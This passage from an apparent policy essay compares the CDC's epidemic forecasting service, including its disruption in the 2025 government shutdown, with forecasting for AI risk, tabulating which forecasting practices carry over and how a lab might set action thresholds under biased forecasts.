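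The service also proved fragile. Critical surveillance systems went offline when the US government shut down in October 2025, according to *A National Lens on Respiratory Illness Activity* (Gillani and Oyefolu, 2025). Newsday reported that layoff notices that month affected about 20 people at the centre. A federal judge then halted the layoffs at CDC (WYSU, *With new cuts at CDC, some fear there's 'nobody to answer the phone'*, 2025). The 2027 budget request would fold the centre's separate budget line into a programme for modernising health data. That might give the forecasters better data, but it would make spending on forecasting harder to track.

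### Which practices carry over

The epidemic forecasters adopted the routines of a weather service within a few years but could not match its forecasting skill. The table makes a similar distinction among the main practices for AI.

| Practice | For AI forecasts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Unchanged | It needs staff and a calendar, whatever the skill |
| Defined event and period | Unchanged | People can agree on the wording beforehand |
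| Dated archive | Unchanged | The Forecast Hub kept one in the middle of a pandemic |
| Probability with its meaning explained | Unchanged | Readers misunderstand the event in both fields |
| Rule for withdrawal | Unchanged | Bad forecasts mislead users in any field |
| Co-design | Altered: outsiders can add questions | A lab may prefer questions with reassuring answers |
| Triggers | Altered: use a forecast for each option, and set an expiry date | Acting changes the outcome, and definitions age |
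| Verification | Altered: score earlier events and the action taken | The final event may never happen |
| Reference forecast | Altered: extend a trend | New events have no base rate |
| Separate forecaster | Altered: give outsiders a legal right to see evidence | Labs hold the data and may hide it |
| Ranges based on past errors | Fails for now | The record is short, and the pace keeps changing |
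| Reruns over past years | Fails for human judgment | People can't forget what happened |
| Value calculated from past hits and misses | Fails for catastrophes | There are no past cases to count |

The practices that do not transfer to AI forecasting all need many past outcomes of the same kind. AI forecasters could use some of these practices for frequent events, such as test scores, but probably not for catastrophes.

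A lab can still allow for errors that it cannot measure exactly. For example, if it should act when the chance of a theft passes 5%, but suspects that its forecasters report only half the true risk, it should act when their forecast passes 2.5%. If the suspicion is wrong, the lab will have prepared too early, but it can limit the loss by starting with steps that are cheap or easy to reverse.
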